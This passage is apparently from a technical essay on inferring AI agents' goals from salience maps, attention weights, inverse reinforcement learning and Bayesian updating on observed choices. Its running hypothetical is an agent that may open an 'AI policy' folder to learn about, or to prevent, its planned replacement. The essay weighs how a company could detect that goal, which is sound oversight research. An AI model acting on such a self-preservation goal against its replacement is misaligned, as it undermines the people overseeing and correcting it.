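A salience map can show that a moving object strongly influences an agent's next move, but the agent may be trying to reach the object or to avoid it. Mott and colleagues saw both. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the agent attended to a point on the ball's path and moved towards the ball when the ball reached that point. In Space Invaders, the agent attended to points on either side of its ship and moved away when a bullet reached one of them. The attention looked much the same in both games, and only the movement that followed showed whether the agent was trying to reach the object or avoid it.

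A map also depends on which output the researcher asks about. Many game-playing networks produce both a choice of action and an estimate of future reward. Mott and colleagues made blur-based maps of a network without built-in attention as it played Ms. Pac-Man. The map for the choice of action highlighted the area around Pac-Man, while the map for the estimate of reward mostly highlighted the score on the screen. An observer who saw only one of these maps could get quite a different idea of what mattered to the agent than an observer who saw only the other.

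*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy. Even a perfect salience map for one frame explains at most a single action, while a goal should help predict what the agent does in many situations, including new ones.

Mott and colleagues tried one new situation. They pasted a picture of a fish, one of the enemies in the game Seaquest, into the agent's view at a time and place where fish never appeared. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. Since the fish existed only in the image, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. The second shot is better evidence of a goal than the attention was, because it suggests that the agent was trying to get rid of the fish. (An agent with a simple habit of firing at anything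 fish-shaped would have done the same.)

### The tunnel in Breakout

Successful Breakout players often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Salience maps of trained agents sometimes highlight the tunnel, which could suggest that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested inferences of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

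A search of 90 papers found 46 claims, spread across 11 of the papers, that used salience maps as evidence about game-playing agents. All 46 treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further evidence, which in one case was more salience maps. Some claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

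To test the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. Such an agent should care about a tunnel wherever it is, so the salience should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the salience weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Flipping the bricks left to right also changed the salience pattern, as did flipping the ball and paddle with them. The salience depended on the tunnel's position as well as on its being a tunnel.

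This result undermines the map as evidence for the claim but doesn't quite refute the claim. Atrey and colleagues measured how the salience changed, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent could have been aiming only at tunnels on the right, or aiming at tunnels in a way this kind of map doesn't detect.

Atrey and colleagues found two more problems in Amidar, a game in which the player travels along passages and avoids enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's character. When they changed the displayed score, for example by resetting it every few moments or counting down from 3,000, the agent played worse, so the score did influence its play, as the map indicated. But the score's salience stayed much the same whether the agent's play suffered a little or a lot, so the map gave almost no information about how the agent was using the score.

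Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed only weak and inconsistent relationships between an enemy's salience and its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer made no clear difference. People who watched the maps had thought that nearby enemies were more salient, which would suit an agent trying to avoid them, but they had apparently seen the pattern they expected.

Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself because the game would never produce a blurred or masked frame, and a network's response to such a frame may mean little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same concern in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and if training has prepared the model for such changes.

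The paper recommends using salience maps to find hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. This leaves open whether the maps can contribute evidence about goals when the experiments are good enough.

### Two balls in Pong

The strongest reply comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each agent, they add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object and average the totals over 50 frames, rather than interpreting single maps by eye. This gives an attention profile, such as 40% on the ball and 20% on the agent's paddle. They then compare the profiles of agents trained under different conditions and check the differences against the agents' behaviour.

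The study used three versions of Pong, a simple table tennis video game. The first had one ball, and the agent gained a point when the ball got past the opponent and lost a point when the ball got past the agent. The second version added another ball that earned no points. In the third, the agent gained a point whenever it hit the second ball and lost a point whenever it missed.

Beylier and colleagues compared 50 agents from each of the two-ball versions. Agents attended more to the original ball when the second one earned nothing, and more to the second ball when hitting it earned points. The separation between the two groups' profiles, measured by a statistic called R, was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). An observer with example profiles from both groups could therefore probably tell which version a new agent had trained on.

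The researchers also put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball they paid more attention to. Three other salience methods gave the same order of preference, although they assigned more than 60% of the salience to the background.

But the second ball's movement changed along with its reward. It bounced off both paddles when it earned nothing, but passed through the opponent's paddle when it earned points. Some of the separation between the groups may therefore come from how the ball moved. A cleaner test would have changed only the reward.

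Agents also kept attending to the second ball when it earned nothing, and sometimes chose it in the trials. Beylier and colleagues see this as misplaced attention that could expose an unintended strategy. A simpler explanation may be that even an agent whose only goal was to get the ball that earned points had trouble telling which one that was. One ball was white and the other yellow, but the agents saw the game in greyscale, and the usual conversion gives the balls nearly identical brightnesses of about 236 and 226 out of 255. The balls also bounced in the same way.

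(The greyscale images also weaken one of the study's checks. Beylier and colleagues swapped the colours of the balls and found that the attention pattern stayed the same, but the agents could hardly have seen the swap.)

An observer who didn't know the reward might have concluded that these agents had a minor interest in the second ball, and the trials would have seemed to confirm it. This might even be correct, since training with a reward for one ball could produce an agent whose goal is to hit balls in general. But an observer can't tell from the attention profile or the choice between the balls whether an agent has that goal or fails to tell the balls apart.

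### The same reward with different attention

The Pong agents all learned by the same method. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied the method instead, training ten agents with each of four standard algorithms on the same network design. At the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents gave the bricks about 60% of their attention, while the A2C and PPO agents gave them about 20%. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400.

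The profiles separated the four algorithms with an R of 0.90, nearly as high as the 0.97 for the two versions of Pong. An observer who expected different attention to mean different goals would have wrongly inferred that the algorithms' goals differed, since all 40 agents had trained on the same reward.

The maps did, however, correctly show which agents depended on the appearance of the bricks. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

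Part of the explanation is that DQN and QR-DQN store past moments of play in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. The buffer's size has no connection to the reward, but when the researchers made it larger, the agents' attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. With a smaller buffer, DQN agents also coped better with the new colours, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

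Other influences have even less to do with goals. In another Pong experiment, doubling the size of the ball greatly increased its share of attention in an untrained network, which had not yet learned to pursue anything.

What an agent attends to also depends on what it already knows. In another task, a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. When the buttons stayed in place, the agent relied mainly on its sense of the arm's position. Agents trained with moving buttons paid more visual attention to the buttons. Both groups had the same goal, but the agents with fixed buttons didn't need to look for the right one. The comparison isn't perfect, since the agents with moving buttons never learned to do the task well. Similarly, the agent with two gauges had no reason to read a gauge for a fact it already knew.

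To infer an agent's goal from its attention using Bayes' rule, an observer needs to know how likely a given attention profile is under each goal. That likelihood depends on the training method, the size of the objects and what the agent already knows. Beylier and colleagues got a clear result from the two versions of Pong because they held most of these things constant and had many agents with known rewards. Someone examining a single agent from another company would usually have neither advantage, but could still use its salience map to find what the agent depends on, then change that thing to see what the agent does.

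### Attention weights in language models

Researchers who study language have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they largely don't. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. These networks use attention weights to combine information from all the words, much as Mott's agent does with the cells of its grid.

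If attention weights explained the network's decision, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's influence, such as gradients. For a recurrent network on film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a much simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65. The recurrent network's correlation is probably lower because its record of one word also contains information about the others, so a high weight on "waste" doesn't mean that the word itself caused the decision.

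Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but a different set emphasising "was" left the prediction essentially unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference too. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

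Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had found the alternative attention weights separately for each review, without training a network to produce them. They therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

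They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context. If the weights highlighted the words that mattered, they should have helped this model too. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Weights the simple model used | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Weights from the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
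| Weights from the network trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't prove that the original network relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They concede that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Goal inference needs faithful explanations because an observer can already produce a plausible story about an agent's motives without looking inside the agent.

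Some researchers thought the debate should not have been about attention weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for the input should use them when salience methods exist for that purpose. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that attempts to settle the debate have been inconclusive and that newer methods combine attention with other parts of the network. One such method, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as standard, extends relevance propagation to the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

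More recent work suggests that attention weights can be useful after calibration. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say that a passage influences an answer if removing it makes that answer less likely. A language model has many attention heads, and their weights differ greatly in how well they predict the effect of removing a passage. When one model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head gave high weights to the three distances in the model's answer, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words.

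Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random passages from a set of training examples and learn how far to trust each head:

influence of a passage = Σ (trust in head × that head's attention to the passage)

The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that need many deletions for every new answer, and they took much less computation. Averaging the attention heads was sometimes quite inaccurate. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a simple score based on which words consistently receive the most attention across layers is about as faithful as more complex techniques.

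Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. This had no measurable effect on two models, possibly harmed a third and had mixed effects on a fourth. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing and doesn't control it. But they confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, while some of the tests that found no effect involved distances of 40 to 90. The largest model had about three billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that companies use as agents.

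Deleting parts of the input can also help explain why an agent chose to look at something. Suppose the folder agent's instructions tell it to follow company rules, and its input also includes an email about a replacement system. If deleting the line about rules makes the agent much less likely to open "AI policy", but deleting the email doesn't, the agent was probably being careful. If only the email's deletion makes a difference, the click probably had something to do with the replacement, but the company still wouldn't know whether the agent wanted to learn about it or prevent it.

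## Why can several goals explain the same choices?

The folder agent might want to learn about its replacement or to prevent it. If both goals would lead to the same clicks, observing more clicks can't show which one it has. A goal is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other goal. A reward function usually isn't identifiable from behaviour in one environment, even when the observer knows exactly how the agent makes decisions. If the observer doesn't know how the agent makes decisions, or is wrong about it, many more goals fit the behaviour.

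### Moving reward from one step to another

Some reward functions differ a great deal and still lead to the same choices. The standard example is potential shaping, which gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for each step like this:

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The agent gets an advance for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back when it leaves.

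Suppose the folder agent can write its summary immediately, or read "AI policy" and then write. There are three states: the start, having read the policy, and having finished. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A summary is worth 1 if the agent writes it immediately and 2 if it reads the policy first. Let the potential be 2 in the state where the agent has read the policy and 0 in the other two states.

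| Step or route | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Start to having read the policy | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| Having read the policy to finished | 2 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |
| Start directly to finished | 1 | 1 |
| Total for reading first | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Total for writing immediately | 1 | 1 |

Reading first is better by 0.8 in both columns, so the same behavior is best under both rewards. This holds for longer routes too, because the shaped reward subtracts whatever it gave early one step later, and the discount makes the two amounts cancel. But the agent's reasons for reading differ. With the original reward, it reads the policy because that improves its summary. With the shaped reward, it gets all its reward from reading and none from the summary. In this environment, the log is the same whether the agent values the knowledge for its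 own sake or needs it for the summary.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards an observer can distinguish. If an agent chooses by softmax with a known temperature, its policy determines its reward except for two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping. The second moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. Suppose the "miscellaneous" folder contains the sales figures half the time. An agent that gets 2 points for finding them and one that gets 2 points for *not* finding them both expect 1 point from opening the folder, so they open it equally often.

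An agent that always takes the best option reveals even less. If the summary written after reading were worth 5 instead of 2, a perfect agent would still read first, but a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 would read first 97% of the time instead of 69%. An observer can therefore use the softmax agent's mistakes to tell how strong its preference is, but a perfect agent makes no mistakes to learn from.

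*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces part of this result to econometrics work from 2002. It notes that a better method cannot remove the ambiguity, because any given data are equally likely under all rewards that produce the same policy. Researchers often add a convention that picks one of these rewards, which gives a unique answer but no new evidence about the agent.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits leads to the same result in the intended use. An observer who only wants to predict the folder agent in the same environment can use either column of the table. The trouble starts when something changes. If the session ended as soon as the agent had read the policy, the first agent would write immediately and the second would still read. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever actions lead to different outcomes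 in the new environment, the inferred reward may put almost no limit on what the agent would do. (For the same reason, watching an agent in several environments can rule out some of the candidates.)

### Agents whose preferences change with time

These results assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. People seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward *t* steps away is 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, the benefit of having exercised 30, and going home 0.

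With *k* = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start, since −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Someone who doesn't foresee this joins and never exercises. Someone who does foresee it never joins, and an observer might conclude that they don't care about the benefits of exercise.

Another person gets 1 point from joining, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. They like being a member but have no use for the gym. Like the first person, they prefer joining by 1 point, and then prefer going home by 1 point. If neither person foresees their own change of mind, they behave identically under softmax choice. But if both became patient, with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, only the first would exercise.

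Skalse and Abate prove that for nearly any environment and any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The one exception is when the exponential discount factor matches the agent's discounting over the first step. An observer therefore can't use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what such a person would do if they were consistent, which is often what someone trying to help them wants to know.

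### Any goal, with the right planner

In all these examples the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They call whatever turns a reward into a policy the "planner", which includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

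Their first theorem is that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. This holds even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. Here are three for a folder agent that opens "AI policy", then "sales", and then writes its summary:

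| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always follows this routine | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action it actually takes, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action it actually takes, 0 for any other | It dislikes everything it does and always chooses the worst option |

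Simplicity gives little reason to prefer any one of the three planner-reward pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table is a description of the behaviour plus a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

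A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of those people's choices would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

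A preference for simpler explanations can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. An agent that maximises a reward behaves the same as one that minimises the negative of that reward, and the second description is only slightly longer.

### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

They propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about planners and rewards that no observation of behaviour could establish. Softmax choice is a strong assumption of this kind. A weaker one is that the agent usually does better than chance at getting what it wants. This would exclude the agent that wants nothing and the agent that always chooses the worst option, but not the agent that wants to do exactly what it does, since that agent is perfectly rational. An observer could exclude that agent by assuming that the reward depends on outcomes and not on the actions themselves. *Normative assumptions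 need not be complex* adds that even a simple assumption can pick out a very complicated reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about what someone else wants. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges that this makes the theorem seem rather academic. But assumptions that work for people may not work for a language model, whose mistakes can be quite unlike a person's.

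An observer can also get evidence about the planner from other sources. Tasks with known goals can help, provided the agent is really trying to do them. A company could also examine the agent's program. If the program predicted the results of several actions and compared them, that would be evidence against the agent following a fixed routine. It would not settle the sign of the reward, because choosing the highest score is the same calculation as choosing the lowest after reversing the sign of every score.

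One could also object that the same argument would rule out discovering laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with starting conditions. They could instead use a "law" that ignores the starting conditions and generates the whole history of the universe. By the same reasoning, this explanation would be about as simple as the usual one, yet nobody concludes that physicists can't discover laws. This suggests that inferring goals is no more problematic than inference in other sciences, but it doesn't supply the missing assumption.

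The ambiguity often makes no difference to prediction. All the explanations in the table predict the same clicks, so a company that only wants to know what its agent will open next can ignore it. But the ambiguity matters when the company gives the agent a better planner, for instance by switching to a stronger model. An agent that wants to write a good summary but works clumsily should then write better ones, while an agent that had been trying and failing to write a bad summary would start to write worse ones. The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf, because they need to know which of its choices were mistakes.

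### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

In practice, observers make assumptions about the planner, and these are never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in these assumptions can cause a very large error in the inferred goal.

One way to measure the distance between two rewards is by how differently they rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and typically about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the distance between the true reward and the inferred one can be at least 0.5.

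A small error about an agent's discount factor can reverse the preference an observer infers. Suppose an agent can read "AI policy" before writing, and its true reward is −90 for reading, 102 for writing after reading, and 1 for writing immediately. Its discount factor is 0.89, but the observer thinks it is 0.9. For the agent, reading first is worth −90 + 0.89 × 102 = 0.78, so it tends to write immediately, and the observer infers a reward that favours writing immediately. But with a discount factor of 0.9, reading first is worth 1.8 under the true reward, so the true reward favours reading first.

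This strange agent has a huge penalty and a huge bonus that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that such rewards exist in every environment where actions affect what happens, but not that real agents are likely to have them.

They also prove that small errors in measuring the policy can be just as damaging. An agent with a very slight preference for "sales" and an agent with a very slight preference for "personnel" open the two folders almost equally often, so a small error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. An error in the softmax temperature is harmless by comparison. With unlimited data it changes the size of the inferred rewards but not how they rank policies. (With only a few choices it matters more, because the temperature determines how much weight each choice gets.)

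Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct cases in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inference, but in these cases the agent must deviate from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They then identify a condition under which the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that when some part of the reward steadily increases, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become attractive again.

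Hong and colleagues tested how errors in an observer's model of an agent affect what the observer infers about the agent's goals. In small grid worlds, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or take a riskier route to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. Some simulated agents underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others planned short-sightedly. In both cases, a small error in the observer's model led to a small error in the inferred value. For a video game about landing a spacecraft, the researchers built a model of human play from ten people's attempts. The more closely the observer's model matched this one, the more accurately the observer inferred where the players were trying to land.

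These tests were fairly easy, because the observer only had to find one number. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would identify a single reward, which sets aside the ambiguity from potential shaping. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, and object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be small for two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. An observer with a short list of plausible goals is closer to the case Hong and colleagues describe, while Skalse and Abate's results matter more for an observer who has no idea what an agent might want.

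An observer's model of the agent can also be badly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent in a grid world that looks at most four steps ahead. It heads for a reward at the bottom because it can't see the one at the top. An observer who assumes softmax choice over the whole grid concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Across the paper's experiments, the observer's inferences were much worse when it assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when it knew the right kind.

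### When the record leaves something out

An observer with a good model of the agent may still lack something the agent saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. An observer using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

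An observer could misread a log of the folder agent's clicks in the same way. Suppose the agent opens "AI policy" only when the user has mentioned an audit, but the log doesn't include the user's messages. The agent would appear to have an erratic interest in AI policy.

Benac and colleagues can't recover the missing information, but they estimate how much must be missing if the decisions were nearly optimal. Their method first infers one reward for all the cases from the recorded data. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for the smallest separate adjustments for each case that would make the remaining decisions look sensible.

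The test used simulated agents that turned left or right at a junction according to a hidden instruction. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted 68% of the actions near the junction, and the adjustments raised this to nearly 100%. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size. With two junctions, they averaged 1.1 when one hidden instruction governed both turns and 2.7 when each turn had its own. Their size therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of turns.

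They then used a simulator of cancer treatment and real records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care, and hid some of the recorded information from the method:

| Information the method received | Decisions predicted without adjustments | Decisions predicted with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one measurement | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
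| Cancer: time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: everything recorded | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

Hiding useful measurements made the adjustments larger, while hiding measurements that mattered little to the decisions made almost no difference. Even when the method had all the data in the intensive-care records, it still needed a sizeable adjustment. Benac and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have used information that wasn't in the database, such as what they saw at the bedside.

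The doctors may also have made mistakes, or wanted different things for different patients. The method can't rule this out, because each adjustment is a change to the reward in one case. A doctor who knew something extra about a patient is therefore mathematically the same as one who had a slightly different goal for that patient. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors had extra knowledge because they trust the doctors' expertise. A company that is unsure whether to trust its agent can't make that assumption as easily.

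### Looking at the same thing for different reasons

Choices of what to observe have ambiguities of their own besides the trade-off between how much an agent wants information and how much attention it takes to get it.

The more goals a piece of information serves, the less an observer learns about an agent's goals from seeing the agent read it. An index of all the company's files would help an agent find the sales figures, the staff records or the plans for its replacement. Suppose an agent that only wants to write its summary opens the index first 90% of the time and a file called "replacement timeline" first 1% of the time. An agent interested in its replacement opens the index first 85% of the time and the timeline first 10% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the agent open the index first should conclude there is a 49% chance that the agent is interested in its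 replacement. If the agent opens the timeline first instead, the probability is 91%.

An agent also needs the same information to avoid something as to find it. Suppose "AI policy" lists the one folder AI systems must not open, which is equally likely to be "personnel" or "miscellaneous". One agent gets a point for opening the permitted folder, and another gets a point for opening the forbidden one. Each has a 50% chance of choosing the folder it wants without reading the policy, and a 100% chance after reading it. Reading raises each agent's expected score by half a point, so under softmax choice they are equally likely to read, and observing the click doesn't change the relative odds of the two goals.

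The agents differ in their next click. If the policy forbids "personnel", each agent opens the folder it wants more than 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. The evidence for an agent's goal is what it does with the information, as it was with the ball and the bullet in Mott and colleagues' games.

Habit weakens the evidence further. A language model may have learned from many examples to start work by reading the rules, so it may open the "AI policy" folder first whatever its goal is. Suppose an agent without this habit would open the folder 90% of the time if it had one goal and 10% of the time if it had another. A single click would then raise the probability of the first goal from 50% to 90%. If the agent instead follows the habit 80% of the time and its goal the other 20%, the chances of a click become 98% and 82%. The same click then raises the probability only to 54%, but an observer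 who doesn't know about the habit would still put it at 90%.

The order of a list can have the same effect. "AI policy" comes first alphabetically, so an agent with the kind of position bias that Wang and colleagues found could open it without any interest in AI policy. Starting at the top can also be sensible, for example if the agent expects the most relevant results first, as in a search engine.

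Order also affects which folders an agent leaves unopened. An agent that works down the list and stops once it has what it needs will never reach the later folders, even those that might have interested it. If the sales figures were in "miscellaneous", the second folder alphabetically, the agent would open two folders and stop. An observer might think it chose to read "AI policy" and ignore "personnel", when it had only started at the top and stopped once it found the figures.

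## How much can be inferred from only a few choices?

A company that sees its agent open "AI policy" can calculate how suspicious to be, but it must first estimate how often an agent with each goal would make that choice. Suppose it runs the agent on the same task in several separate sessions. The agent remembers nothing between sessions, and the company records only which folder it opens first. The company considers three goals:

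| Goal | Prior | "Sales" | "AI policy" | "Personnel" | "Miscellaneous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 90% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Learning about its replacement | 1% | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Browsing | 9% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These numbers are invented. The chance that an agent doing its task opens "AI policy" is 5% rather than zero because a careful agent might check for rules first.

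When the agent opens "AI policy", Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.045 to doing the task, 0.006 to the replacement goal and 0.0225 to browsing. The company rescales these and repeats the calculation for each further session:

| Sessions, all starting with "AI policy" | Doing the task | Learning about its replacement | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 61% | 8% | 31% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
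| 3 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The first click makes the replacement goal eight times as probable, but it is still the least likely of the three explanations. After two clicks, the agent is probably not doing its task, and browsing is a more likely explanation than the replacement goal.

### The evidence in each choice

An agent interested in its replacement is 12 times as likely to open "AI policy" as an agent doing its task, but only 2.4 times as likely as a browsing agent, so browsing is harder to rule out. The odds that the agent is interested in its replacement rather than browsing start at 1 to 9, and the evidence must multiply them by 180 to reach 20 to 1. Opening "AI policy" five times in a row multiplies the odds by 80, and six times multiplies them by 191, so the company needs to see six.

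A run of six would be unusual even for an agent with the replacement goal, which would produce one only about 5% of the time. Its other picks count against the goal. Opening "sales" or "personnel" multiplies the odds by 0.6, and opening "miscellaneous" multiplies them by 0.4. To find the average evidence per pick, the company takes the logarithm of each factor and weights it by how often this agent makes that pick:

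0.60 ln 2.4 + 0.15 ln 0.6 + 0.15 ln 0.6 + 0.10 ln 0.4 = 0.28

Evidence is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 means multiplying the starting odds by 180, which takes 5.19 nats. At an average of 0.28 nats per pick, the company needs about 19 picks, though after 19 picks the odds would still be below 20 to 1 about half the time. Ruling out the goal of doing the task takes fewer picks, even though the odds start at 1 to 90. Each pick gives an average of 1.40 nats, so about six are enough.

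A single choice can also change which explanation is most likely. If the agent opened "AI policy" in three sessions and "sales" in the fourth, the probability of the replacement goal would fall from 59% to 42%, and browsing would again be more likely.

### How far the prior decides the answer

The company had little basis for its 1% prior. Here are the results for other priors, with the remaining probability always split ten to one between doing the task and browsing:

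| Prior for the replacement goal | After one opening | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 12% | 68% |
| 1% | 8% | 59% | 95% |
| 10% | 49% | 94% | 99.6% |

After three openings, two people who agree about how each kind of agent behaves can still disagree about the probability, with one putting it at 12% and the other at 94%, because they started with different priors. If a company publishes the likelihood ratios, which both people accept, readers can apply their own priors.

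The priors of the other goals matter too. If the prior for browsing were 1% instead of 9%, with the difference added to doing the task, three openings would raise the probability of the replacement goal to 89%. If the prior for browsing were 30%, with the increase taken from the task, they would raise it to only 31%.

The likelihoods are also guesses. If agents doing their task checked "AI policy" first 20% of the time instead of 5%, and opened "sales" first 65% of the time, then after three openings the probability would be 20% for the replacement goal and 67% for doing the task. The company could measure the likelihoods by watching agents whose goal it knows, and probably should before arguing about priors.

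### When the picks are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the picks are independent, given the goal. Suppose the agent does remember earlier sessions, and after the first one it repeats its first choice 80% of the time. An agent with the replacement goal then repeats "AI policy" with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and a browsing agent does so with probability 0.85. Each repetition multiplies the odds of the replacement goal over browsing by only 1.08. Three openings raise the probability of the replacement goal to 10%, rather than the 59% that independent picks would give, and 56 in a row are needed to favor it over browsing by 20 to 1.

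In the extreme case, running a model a thousand times on the same input at a sampling temperature of zero would give the company one pick and 999 copies of it.

Clicks within a session depend on one another for a different reason. An agent rarely needs to open the same folder twice. Suppose it opens "AI policy" and then "sales". If it never reopens a folder, the second click was a choice among three, and the company should divide each remaining folder's probability by the sum of the three. The replacement goal then has a posterior of 5%, compared with 2% if the clicks are treated as independent. If the agent goes on to open all four folders, the last click gives no evidence, because only one folder was left.

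### When the right explanation is not on the list

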